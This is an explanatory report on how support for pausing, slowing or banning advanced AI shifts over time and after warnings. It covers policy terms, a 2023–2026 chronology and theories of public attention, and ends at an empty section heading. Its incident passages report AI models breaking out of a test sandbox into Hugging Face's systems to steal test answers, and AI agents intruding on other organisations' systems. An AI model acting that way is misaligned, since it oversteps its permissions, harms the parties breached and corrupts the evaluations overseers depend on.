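# How public and elite support for restricting AI development changes over time and after warnings

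## The terms used and the main events since 2023

Since 2023, researchers, company leaders and politicians have proposed many ways to limit the development of the most capable AI systems. The proposals include rules on testing, a slower pace, a temporary stop, and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Whether a government adopts any of these depends in part on the opinions of the public and of people with influence over AI policy. Those opinions can change gradually over years, as AI improves and people grow used to it, or suddenly after a warning or an accident.

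In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence in the United States and to pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules. The bill has not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee that month (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*), and Sanders plans to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Suppose it fails again and someone reintroduces it every year, while AI becomes more capable and more alarming. The pause could become easier to pass, because more people would have a reason to worry. It could also become harder, because more people and firms would depend on the technology, and people who had heard many warnings might have stopped listening.

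How support changes over time affects when advocates of a pause need to act. If concern grows by itself, they lose little support by waiting. If it fades, or matters only for a few weeks after something goes wrong, they need to have done most of the preparation beforehand. Some people who doubt that anyone can slow AI down well still want that preparation done early. In July 2026, Danny Sawyer, a Google employee, signed a statement calling for this because he thought a planned approach was better than a panicked response to a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

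### From safety standards to a ban

A restriction is any policy that limits AI development. The mildest kind is a safety standard, which is a rule or guideline on how developers test, secure or report on their systems. Developers who meet the standard can work as fast as they like. Standards can be binding, with audits and penalties, or voluntary. In September 2026, on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, two other House members introduced a bill that would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for the safe use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Common Dreams noted that no company would have to follow them.

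A slowdown means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the development of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. Company leaders usually call this pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He means that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators should confirm they have done so. The choice of word matters politically. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, argued that the July 2026 statement drew so many signatures partly because its drafters avoided "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown". They also asked only for the tools to slow AI down later, which a person can support without wanting a slowdown now.

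A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary stop to some kinds of AI development. It can end on a set date or when a condition is met. The best-known proposal, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, and called for a stop of at least six months. The Sanders–Casar pause would instead last until the new regulator is running. Pauses also differ in what they stop. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said its pause would cover only the training of models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, and that other research and products already on sale could continue. It suggested setting the threshold by the amount of computation used in a training run, since most researchers considered computation a fair proxy for a model's power.

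A ban is a legal prohibition on developing a class of AI, with no fixed end. In practice, it can be hard to distinguish from a pause, as with a statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. The signatories asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly backs it. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described this as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). "Ban" seems the better label, because the proposal has no end date and nobody knows when, or whether, its conditions could be met. But someone who would sign the statement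 might well refuse to sign a permanent prohibition such as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

Definitions of the AI to be banned also vary. Hardin, writing for the institute, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it much more broadly, including systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that could easily be modified to do so. Two people who both say they favour banning superintelligence may therefore have quite different systems in mind.

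Amodei supports slowing AI development but opposes pausing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements. Three are safety standards: risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. The other two would slow development, through speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the building of its successors and a governed pace for the frontier as a whole. In the same essay he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he thinks AI can be built safely. These reasons are consistent with going somewhat slower, at least if the slower country keeps its lead. Wanting a slowdown is therefore not enough to count someone as a supporter of a pause, and this also applies to survey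 respondents who pick "slow down" from a list.

A person can support a strict restriction on AI without supporting every milder one. For example, someone may favour a ban on superintelligence but oppose a slowdown, because the ban can be narrow while a slowdown affects every company at the frontier. Hardin presents the October 2025 statement as an alternative to slowing AI down. In this account, its supporters want rapid work on controllable tools for health, energy and education, but no work on machines that surpass people.

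### Support, salience and mobilisation

Support is the share of people who say they favour a policy when asked. Respondents give up nothing by answering, and the pollster chooses the options. For example, in September 2026, CBS News and YouGov asked Americans whether AI companies should stop development, slow it, keep the current pace or speed up. Quinnipiac University instead offered the options of stopping or slowing down until someone can evaluate the systems' safety. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives both wordings. Respondents to the CBS poll who wanted a conditional pause had to pick the closest option.

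Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, for instance when they vote. A voter can sincerely favour a pause on AI development and still choose a candidate entirely on the price of housing. Legislators know this, so they have little reason to hurry on a policy with wide support but low salience. Support and salience can also change separately. If support stayed level for years while the number of people who would switch their vote over AI doubled, a survey that asked only about support would miss the change.

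Mobilisation means turning concern into organised action such as protest, lobbying, donations, votes or bills. Protesters stood outside OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco in September 2026, and the Sanders–Casar bill is another example. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that voters in the November 2026 midterm elections passed 46 of 47 measures restricting the construction of data centres, the large buildings that house AI hardware. Sanders took this as an "unmistakable message" to Congress. The votes show that people will organise over AI, but not how far they would do so for a pause on advanced systems, because someone can vote against a nearby data centre over its effect on the local environment and have no opinion about superintelligence.

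Elites are people whose position gives them unusual influence on AI policy, whatever their opinions or wealth: researchers, company leaders, legislators and officials. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a campaign passing from "AI skeptics, academics and local data center opponents" to the co-founders and chief scientists of the leading companies. By this definition, the academics were already elites, but the local opponents of data centres were not. Some people are harder to classify. Prince Harry signed the October 2025 statement and can attract attention, but he has no role in AI policy. An ordinary engineer at OpenAI has little influence alone, but perhaps a good deal as one of a thousand signatories.

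Elites make decisions directly and also send elite cues, which are signals from a trusted leader or party that people use to form opinions on subjects they have not studied. When President Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", he was both stating his administration's policy and giving Republican voters a cue. Because elites and the public can influence each other, it is hard to tell who is following whom.

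### Three kinds of warning

An expert warning is a public statement by informed people that harm may come, made without a new harmful event. In May 2023, the heads of the main AI companies and many leading scientists signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). No harmful event had occurred that week, so readers had only the signatories' judgement to go on. The signatories did not ask for any particular restriction.

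An incident is a real event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A disaster is an event that severely harms many people. The Hugging Face breach was far from a disaster. Amodei observed that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, which he said makes the breach easy to dismiss.

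He argued that the breach should not be dismissed, because a more capable group of AI agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. He was in effect calling it a warning shot, meaning an incident serious enough to reveal a larger danger but limited enough to leave time to act. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) uses the phrase for the summer's incidents. People who accept the same facts about an incident can still disagree about whether it was a warning shot, because the label depends on a guess about what would happen with stronger systems.

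Political scientists use a related term, focusing event, for a sudden, harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem at the same time. A warning shot is defined by what it reveals, so an incident that alarms every specialist but never reaches the evening news could be a warning shot without being a focusing event. A focusing event may open a policy window, a short period in which a stalled proposal can pass. Repeated warnings can instead lead to warning fatigue, a weaker response to warnings after people have heard many of them or after some seemed false.

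Real warnings usually come close together. The employees' statement of July 2026 came out within days of the news about Hugging Face. A week later, Representative Josh Gottheimer asked for mandatory rules, citing both the breaches and the employees' letter (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). His words don't show which of the two prompted him, or whether he would have asked without either.

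### Chronology, March 2023 to December 2026

- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute published its open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety released the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
- 22 October 2025: a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on superintelligence, a date that Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms.
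- March 2026: Sanders prepared a bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres, and the draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement.
- June 2026: Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, as Quartz (2026) reported.
- Summer 2026: OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, the most prominent of several cases, listed by Hendrix, in which agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems.
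- 28 July 2026: more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help develop the means for a slowdown.
- September 2026: Amodei called for a slowdown, and Trump rejected the idea the same month.
- 23 September 2026: Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).
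- 3 November 2026: Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.
- 2 December 2026: Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech, which has no legal force, and again asked Congress for the pause and the ban.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A list of dates does not show whether one event caused the next. The best evidence for the direction of opinion is a survey in which pollsters ask comparable samples the same question year after year. Such a survey can establish a trend but cannot explain it by itself. If the pollsters change a few words, the trend may be an artefact. Researchers check for this with wording tests, in which they give different people different versions of a question at the same time. The gap between the answers shows how much of the apparent support depends on the phrasing.

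Experiments can establish cause. Researchers show a warning to a random half of the participants and something neutral to the rest, so any difference between the halves beyond chance comes from the warning. But reading a paragraph on a screen is a poor imitation of months of news. Comparing surveys from before and after a real incident is more realistic, but without a control group, the incident's effect is hard to separate from that of other events. In the summer and autumn of 2026, for example, the breaches, the employees' statement, Amodei's essay and an election campaign all overlapped.

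Theories of public attention give reasons why concern might build, fade or come in bursts, which helps researchers decide what to look for. Arguments between advocates and sceptics are useful mainly for the assumptions they expose. The dated record of what researchers, executives and politicians have said and signed shows who changed position and in what order. It shows much less about why, because people rarely publish their motives.

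If campaigners once won a restriction on another technology before any disaster, then this can happen, and the case may show how they did it. But we cannot tell from one case how often it happens, because people tend to remember the campaigns that succeeded and the disasters that changed the law, while warnings that everyone ignored without consequence leave few traces.

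## Theories of how public attention and political demand rise and fall

Five theories from political science and sociology help explain why public concern comes and goes. They explain different things, so several can be right at once. Anthony Downs's theory is about attention, Christopher Wlezien's is about whether people want more or less of a policy, and John Kingdon's is about when a proposal can pass. John Zaller's is about where people get their opinions, and Mark Granovetter's is about when they act on them. None of these theories was developed for AI, so the predictions for AI are extensions of the original arguments.

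### The issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to a domestic problem usually goes through a cycle, whether or not the problem itself is getting worse. The cycle has five stages, which Cahn summarises briefly and Simonpoli (2023) describes at more length in a student guide for the London School of Economics:

1. The problem exists, and may already be severe, but only experts, advocates and the people it harms pay attention to it.
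2. A striking event alarms the public. People are also optimistic at this point, and expect society to solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise that a real solution would be expensive, or that large groups would have to give something up.
4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, some feel threatened by the changes a solution would require, and others are bored. By now another problem has often reached the second stage and is competing for attention.
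5. The problem enters what Downs called "a twilight realm", in which interest is low but occasionally revives.

Simonpoli lists three features of problems that tend to go through the cycle. Most people don't suffer from these problems themselves, so nothing in their daily lives reminds them. The arrangements that cause the problems benefit either a majority or a powerful minority, who would lose from a solution. The problems are also not exciting enough to hold an audience for long, which matters if, as Downs thought, much of the public treats news as entertainment.

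The risk that people lose control of advanced AI has the first two features. Nobody has lived through such a catastrophe, and many people and firms benefit from the technology. Downs's theory therefore predicts that demand for a pause would be strongest in the first weeks after an incident such as the Hugging Face breach, then weaken as people learned what they would have to give up for a pause, even if the next models were more dangerous. Job losses might work differently. If AI put a large share of the population out of work, those people would be reminded of the problem every day and might stay angry. AI also keeps producing new, dramatic events, and each could start the cycle again.

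Downs based his theory on his impression of the environmental movement and did not measure attention. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it on the US federal government. They recorded 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted these changes by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. For the environment, 67% of the changes fell in the 1970s. For natural resources, which had an earlier burst in the 1930s, the busiest decade had only 29%. The peaks came when public concern was highest or just afterwards.

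Government activity fell after the peak but stayed above its earlier level. In five areas, including defence, welfare and transport, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This agrees with Downs, who wrote that problems that have been through the cycle almost always keep more attention than they had at first. But Peters and Hogwood counted what the government did, and officials can keep reorganising an agency for years after public attention has moved elsewhere. Their figures are therefore better evidence of lasting government activity than of lasting public interest.

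Peters and Hogwood also complained that Downs left the order of events unclear. People might realise the costs before the government acts, or only afterwards, when officials try to carry out a new law. For AI, the order could determine whether a burst of alarm has any lasting effect. If Congress creates a regulator while people are alarmed, it will still exist when they lose interest, but if they realise the costs first, Congress may never create one.

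### The thermostat

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, starts from the way pollsters ask about government spending. They don't ask how many billions the government should spend on defence, because few people have a figure in mind. They ask whether it is spending too much, too little or about the right amount. The answer depends both on the level a person would like and on the level that exists, or that the person believes exists. Wlezien writes this as

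R = P* − P

where P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the current level, and R is the demand for more. If R is positive, people want more of the policy, and if it is negative, they want less. It follows that R can change for two reasons: ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP. Either people come to prefer a different level, or the government changes the policy. The second case resembles a thermostat, which stops calling for heat once the room is warm enough, although the setting on the dial is the same as before.

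This could mislead someone reading polls about AI. Suppose the strictness of AI rules is measured from 0 (no rules) to 100 (a ban on all AI development), and five voters prefer levels of 20, 40, 60, 70 and 80. The current rules are at 30, so four of the five want stricter ones. Congress then passes a law requiring audits, which raises the level to 50. The voter at 40 now thinks the rules go too far, and only three voters still want stricter ones. The table also shows what would happen if Congress passed a stronger law, or if a serious incident followed the audit law and raised everyone's preferred level by 15.

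| Situation | Current level (P) | Want stricter rules | Want looser rules | Middle voter's demand (R) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the law | 30 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| After the audit law | 50 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 60 − 50 = 10 |
| After a stronger law instead | 65 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 60 − 65 = −5 |
| After the audit law and an incident | 50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 75 − 50 = 25 |

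None of the five voters has changed what they want between the first two rows, but support for tougher AI rules drops from 80% to 60%. A newspaper might report that drop and wrongly conclude that people had stopped worrying.

Wlezien tested the theory with American surveys from 1973 to 1991 on defence and five kinds of social spending, such as health and education. For each year he subtracted the percentage of people who said "too much" was being spent from the percentage who said "too little", then compared changes in this figure with changes in congressional appropriations. The public's wish for more spending fell when appropriations rose and grew when Congress cut them. P* cannot be observed directly, so for defence he used the share of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union minus the share who liked it as a stand-in, reasoning that people want more defence spending when the threat seems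 greater.

The equivalent for AI would be how dangerous people think it is. If Congress passed nothing for five years while AI became visibly more powerful and alarming, P would stay the same, P* would rise, and the demand for restriction would grow every year. Downs would expect interest to decline over the same period. Both forecasts can come true, with support rising while salience falls, because a person may feel more strongly that the rules are too weak and still think about the subject less often.

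The thermostatic effect depends on people noticing changes in policy. Wlezien expected it where policy is clearly defined and salient, and thought the public might not respond at all in some areas. Few voters are likely to have heard of a law that makes AI developers publish their safety procedures, so such a law may not reduce demand for regulation much. But a weak law that is widely publicized could reduce demand as much as a strong one, since people respond to the level of regulation they believe exists. Advocates of a pause therefore have some reason to fear a well-publicized compromise.

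Wlezien admitted that his picture of the public might seem "far too stylized". Most people know little about policy, so it may seem odd that they could adjust their demands to it. Stuart Soroka, who later wrote a book with Wlezien on the subject, accepts in the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left* that research on the public's ignorance is partly correct. But he says there are many times when public opinion as a whole still responds sensibly to policy.

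A more serious limit is that the theory does not fit every issue. Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, divide issues into partisan, nonpartisan and "cultural shift" issues, and find that opinion behaves like a thermostat only on partisan issues. On cultural-shift issues, opinion follows a long trend as a society's values change, and a new law does not reverse it. Nobody knows yet which group AI belongs to. If distrust of AI is part of a slow change in values, support for restriction could keep rising even after Congress passes several laws.

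The theory also applies only to questions about whether people want more or less of a policy. Whether Congress should ban superintelligence is a question about one fixed policy, so a new law on audits need not change anyone's answer. Interpreting a drop in support as a thermostat effect therefore requires checking which type of question the pollster asked.

### Policy windows and focusing events

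Strong demand does not guarantee a law. Governments can attend to only a few problems at a time, and Signé (2026) notes in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* that they never adopt some of the policies that reach the agenda. Kingdon studied how subjects get onto the agenda. His 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, drew on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979, according to SuperSummary's guide of the same title.

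DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that Kingdon divided policymaking into three separate streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem that needs action, perhaps because of an accident. In the policy stream, specialists write and revise proposals, often for years and often without an audience. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and who holds office. Most of the time, the three streams have little to do with one another. A policy window opens when someone can join them by presenting an existing proposal as the answer to a problem that politicians currently want to solve.

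Proposals have to be written before a crisis because writing a workable one takes longer than the policy window stays open. When a crisis makes legislators want to do something about AI, they have to choose among the proposals that already exist. A crisis therefore helps whoever has a proposal ready, even if it may not be the best response to what happened. An incident with an AI agent could equally help people with a draft pause bill or people with a plan to build defensive AI faster.

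On this theory, reintroducing the Sanders–Casar bill every year makes sense even if it keeps failing, because its supporters can improve the text and have it ready for when a window opens. The employees' statement of July 2026 also fits the theory, since it asked the government to develop the means for a slowdown before anyone had decided on one. Political changes can also open a window. The Democrats' victory in the midterms changes who controls Congress in January 2027, although Trump, who opposes a slowdown, will still be able to veto bills.

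The events that open policy windows, called focusing events, work differently at different times and in different policy areas, according to the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied natural disasters and industrial accidents in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998). Most of them changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field, and some led interest groups to mobilise. Groups then fought over how to describe the event, with some trying to widen the issue and others trying to contain it. After an AI incident, campaigners would probably call it a sign of worse to come, while the company would probably call it a fault in one test.

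Some events affect politics more than others. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The visible damage from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident led to less change, because its effects were hard to see and, in Birkland's view, the field was already polarised. The Hugging Face breach was more like Three Mile Island. It was sudden, but few people could see any damage. By Birkland's reasoning, it should have alarmed specialists much more than it influenced Congress.

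Critics of Kingdon mainly object that almost any outcome fits his theory. Its supporters can say that the window was open if a law passes after a crisis, or that the streams failed to meet if none does. Anyone who starts from successful laws and looks back will nearly always find a problem, a proposal and some willing politicians. Birkland's method is less open to this objection because he started from the events and then looked for changes. A fair test for AI would be to list the incidents first, without knowing what followed, and then count how many led to a new rule.

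### Elite cues

Few voters have time to study AI policy, but most will give an opinion on it when a pollster asks. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), Zaller explained where such opinions come from. Politicians, experts and other elites send out arguments through the news, and people who follow politics closely receive more of them. People accept most of the arguments they receive, but reject those they recognise as coming from the other political side. Recognising the other side takes some knowledge, so attentive people are also the most selective. People rarely have a finished opinion when a pollster calls, so they answer from whatever considerations come to mind.

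Suppose a Republican voter remembers four things about AI, three of which favour a pause. If she answers from the first one she thinks of, there is a 75% chance she supports a pause. She then hears two Republican leaders argue against slowing down, and accepts both arguments. Now three of the six things she remembers favour a pause, so the chance falls to 50%, even though she has not forgotten or rejected anything she believed before.

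When elites agree, nearly all the arguments favor the same side, and the whole public moves toward it, with attentive people moving furthest. When elites divide by party, attentive people follow their own side and the parties move apart, while inattentive people change little. In Zaller's best-known example, the Vietnam War, the Americans who followed politics most closely supported the war most early on, when leaders of both parties backed it. After the leaders split, attentive liberals and conservatives did too.

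The May 2023 statement on extinction risk was close to the first case, since company heads and leading scientists signed it together and it asked for nothing that a party would obviously oppose. By September 2026, Sanders was demanding a ban and Trump was rejecting even a slowdown. Zaller's theory predicts that Democrats and Republicans who follow the news would diverge on AI from then on. Polls from autumn 2026 can test this, but a figure for total support might not show the change, because gains among Democrats could offset losses among Republicans.

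Expert statements also have to be new to change opinion. In *What Moves Public Opinion?*, Page, Shapiro and Dempsey (1987) expected opinion to change when credible new information contradicted something many people believed, but not when news closely resembled what people had been hearing for months or years. On that view, a tenth open letter with the same message as the first would have almost no effect, even on readers who trusted every signatory. Researchers who surveyed the public afterward might infer warning fatigue, even if nobody had become less willing to listen.

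Critics of Zaller usually object that he makes voters too passive. In experiments that the political scientist John Bullock published in 2011, participants read about a policy and learned where the parties stood on it. When they had real information about the policy's content, it affected their attitudes at least as much as the party cues did. Bullock added that people rarely have such information. They probably have even less about AI, which is new and technical, so the objection may be weaker for AI than for a familiar subject such as taxes.

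### Thresholds and hidden preferences

Even if most people favour a pause, they may do nothing about it. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) covers decisions whose costs and benefits depend on how many others have already joined. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter's main example was a riot, where a larger crowd makes each person less likely to be arrested, but he thought the model could also apply to strikes, voting and adopting new technology.

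An open letter by employees of AI companies is a good example. An engineer who signs alone may lose her job, but a company cannot easily dismiss a thousand people. Each employee has a threshold, the number of others who must sign before she will. If 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the one with threshold 0 signs first. The one with threshold 1 then signs, followed by the one with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

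If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51, and no opinion poll could tell the two groups apart. But the letter now ends with one signature, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. A journalist would probably conclude that engineers at the first company are worried and that almost nobody at the second is. Granovetter warned against inferring members' opinions from a group's behaviour in this way.

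The general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the proportion of people who have joined by time t and F(r) is the proportion whose threshold is at or below r. If 60% have signed by today, tomorrow's total is everyone with a threshold of 60% or less. The process stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined.

Granovetter also tried thresholds that followed a bell curve instead of an artificial row. He kept the group at 100 people and the average threshold at 25, and varied only how widely the thresholds were spread. No more than about six people joined while the standard deviation stayed below about 12.2, but nearly all of them joined just above that value. He found no obvious sociological explanation for the jump, which results from how individual choices add up mathematically.

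Chance and friendship also affect how many people join. If organisers draw groups of 100 at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, 37% of the groups will contain nobody willing to go first. Another 14% will have exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, so in just over half of the groups at most one person acts. Granovetter also imagined a person with a threshold of 50% in a crowd where 48 of 100 have joined. If she counts friends double, and 15 of her 20 friends have joined, she perceives 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, as having joined, so she joins too.

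For AI, the model predicts long quiet periods and sudden surges that polls would not reveal in advance. A warning could set off a large movement by slightly lowering a few people's thresholds, or set off none despite worrying almost everyone. Organisers can improve their chances by finding people willing to go first, or by lowering the risk for the next few, for example by collecting signatures in private and publishing them all at once.

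Granovetter did not test the model on real events. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, question its assumption that people know their thresholds exactly and never act on a whim. They simulated groups of 100 people who usually followed their thresholds but sometimes joined too early, joined too late or dropped out, with an average error rate of 3%. The thresholds followed Granovetter's critical case, with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Without errors, 25% of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With errors, all the groups reached full participation, mostly within 25 rounds, because a few impulsive people filled the gaps at which the process would otherwise have stopped.

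Groups of 1,000 with errors reached full participation in about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained hard to predict. This suggests that a mass movement on AI depends more on how much people care, and less on the luck of who is present, than Granovetter's example implies. His example may still describe small groups well. If a handful of companies are each waiting for another to slow down first, a single chief executive could keep them all stuck. These results come from simulations, so they show only what could happen under certain assumptions.

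In work from the late 1980s and 1990s, the economist Timur Kuran added that people may publicly support something they privately oppose because they would otherwise lose friends, a job or their safety. Each person weighs the discomfort of pretending against the penalty for speaking out, which shrinks as more people speak out. A regime, or a consensus within an industry, can therefore look stable until a small event leads a few people to be honest and others quickly follow. Macy and Evtushenko mention Kuran's idea among the explanations for why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union came as a surprise.

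Hidden preferences seem more likely inside AI companies, or among politicians who depend on the industry's donations, than among the general public, because a person answering an anonymous survey has little to lose by being honest. The main difficulty with the theory is that hidden opinions are hard to observe in advance, so after any surprise it is easy to say that people had been pretending. To test the theory, researchers could ask employees of one AI company whether they support a slowdown, both anonymously and under their own names, before any protest took place. Much higher support in the anonymous answers would be evidence that employees were hiding their views.

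### Predictions for three situations

The five theories differ most about what happens in years without a disaster.

| Theory | After a warning | After a new law | After years without disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue-attention cycle | Attention jumps if the warning is dramatic, then falls as people notice the costs of acting | Public attention falls, but new agencies continue the work | Attention is low, with short revivals, but higher than before the first alarm |
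| Thermostat | Demand for stricter rules rises if people now think AI is more dangerous | Demand falls if people notice the law, even if their preferred level is the same | Demand rises if AI seems more dangerous and the rules stay the same; it falls if AI seems safer |
| Policy windows | A bill can pass if a proposal is ready and politicians are willing | The window closes, and further proposals have to wait | Bills rarely pass, but advocates can prepare them, and an election may open a window |
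| Elite cues | The whole public moves if leaders agree; the parties move apart if they don't | Opinion depends on whether both parties' leaders back the law | Opinion changes little unless leaders change their message |
| Thresholds and hidden preferences | Nearly identical opinions can lead to a mass movement or to nothing | Some activists stop because they have what they wanted, and others may follow them | Little happens in public, but a small event can still set off a surge |

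## The debate over whether support for restricting AI will grow or fade

People who work on AI policy have argued in essays and the comments on them about whether support for restricting AI will grow or fade. Nearly all of them expect AI to become much more powerful. Some think this will frighten people into restricting it, while others think people will have too much to lose by doing so.

### Reasons to expect support to grow

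Researcher Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) predicted that governments would tighten AI rules as the technology spread, even without a special push from campaigners. It gave three reasons: AI would improve noticeably over years, people often plan ahead and listen to experts, and almost everyone cares about not being killed by AI. Barnett thought it 60–90% likely that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules that included sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models. As evidence, he noted that in 2023 President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety and Britain had held a summit on the subject, although AI had done little harm by then.

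Trump has since repealed Biden's order. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for regulation in 2023 and told it two years later that none was needed. AI improved greatly over those two years while federal policy loosened, the opposite of what Barnett expected. But the repeal followed a change of president, so it is weak evidence that ordinary people had become less worried.

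In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Barnett noted that before 2022 few people who worried about AI risk were demanding strict rules immediately, but that such demands were now common. He expected better AI to lead to more calls for regulation, and more extreme ones. He feared that governments would pass hasty rules based on poor evidence.

Job losses could lead people with a general worry about AI to vote on it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, although it played no part in the 2024 one. His paper *The Coming AI Backlash* cites two studies that found the capabilities of leading models doubling about every four months. Eight more doublings before the election would make them roughly 250 times more capable. His forecast also depends on AI taking enough jobs to make the issue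 personal, because voters do not experience a model's capabilities directly. He doubts that productivity statistics will console people who have lost their livelihoods.

*AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization*, which tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, supports part of this. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) had the least. But someone who loses a job to AI may want unemployment benefits or a tax on AI companies, and neither would stop a company from training a more powerful model. Anger about jobs will help advocates of a pause only if people see a pause as the remedy.

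More incidents could also increase support. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, imagined a future in which someone used AI to make a virus that killed about 1,000 people, and the public forgot about it as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Stefan Schubert replied that people understand oil spills and do not expect one to lead to many more. He thought harm from a poorly understood technology that was becoming more powerful every year would alarm them much more. Barnett, who quotes both, agreed with Schubert.

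Brookings describes a similar pattern with cars, television and the internet, in which problems accumulated, the public demanded action and governments wrote rules. But governments responded to dangerous cars with safety standards and did not pause the development of new models. The pattern is therefore better evidence that support for AI standards will grow than that support for a pause will.

At least one company leader, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, says visible risks changed the policies he wanted. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that required only transparency because it thought stricter rules should wait until the risks were more definite. In 2026 Amodei wrote that "now the risks are clearly here" and asked for binding regulation.

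David Krueger, an AI researcher who wants a pause, thinks leaders will act once they see that they themselves are in danger. In most past disasters, politicians could wait because their own lives were not at risk. A superintelligence that escaped human control could kill them along with everyone else, and Krueger expects leaders who understand this to treat the threat like a possible war. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both at least claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament.

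Krueger's comparison with nuclear weapons also counts against his argument. The governments that first understood nuclear weapons raced to build them, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how to disarm. A president who realises how powerful AI could become may decide that it is too dangerous to build, but may instead decide that the United States has to build it before China does. Krueger's argument works only if leaders also believe that winning the race would not protect them.

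### Reasons to expect support to fade

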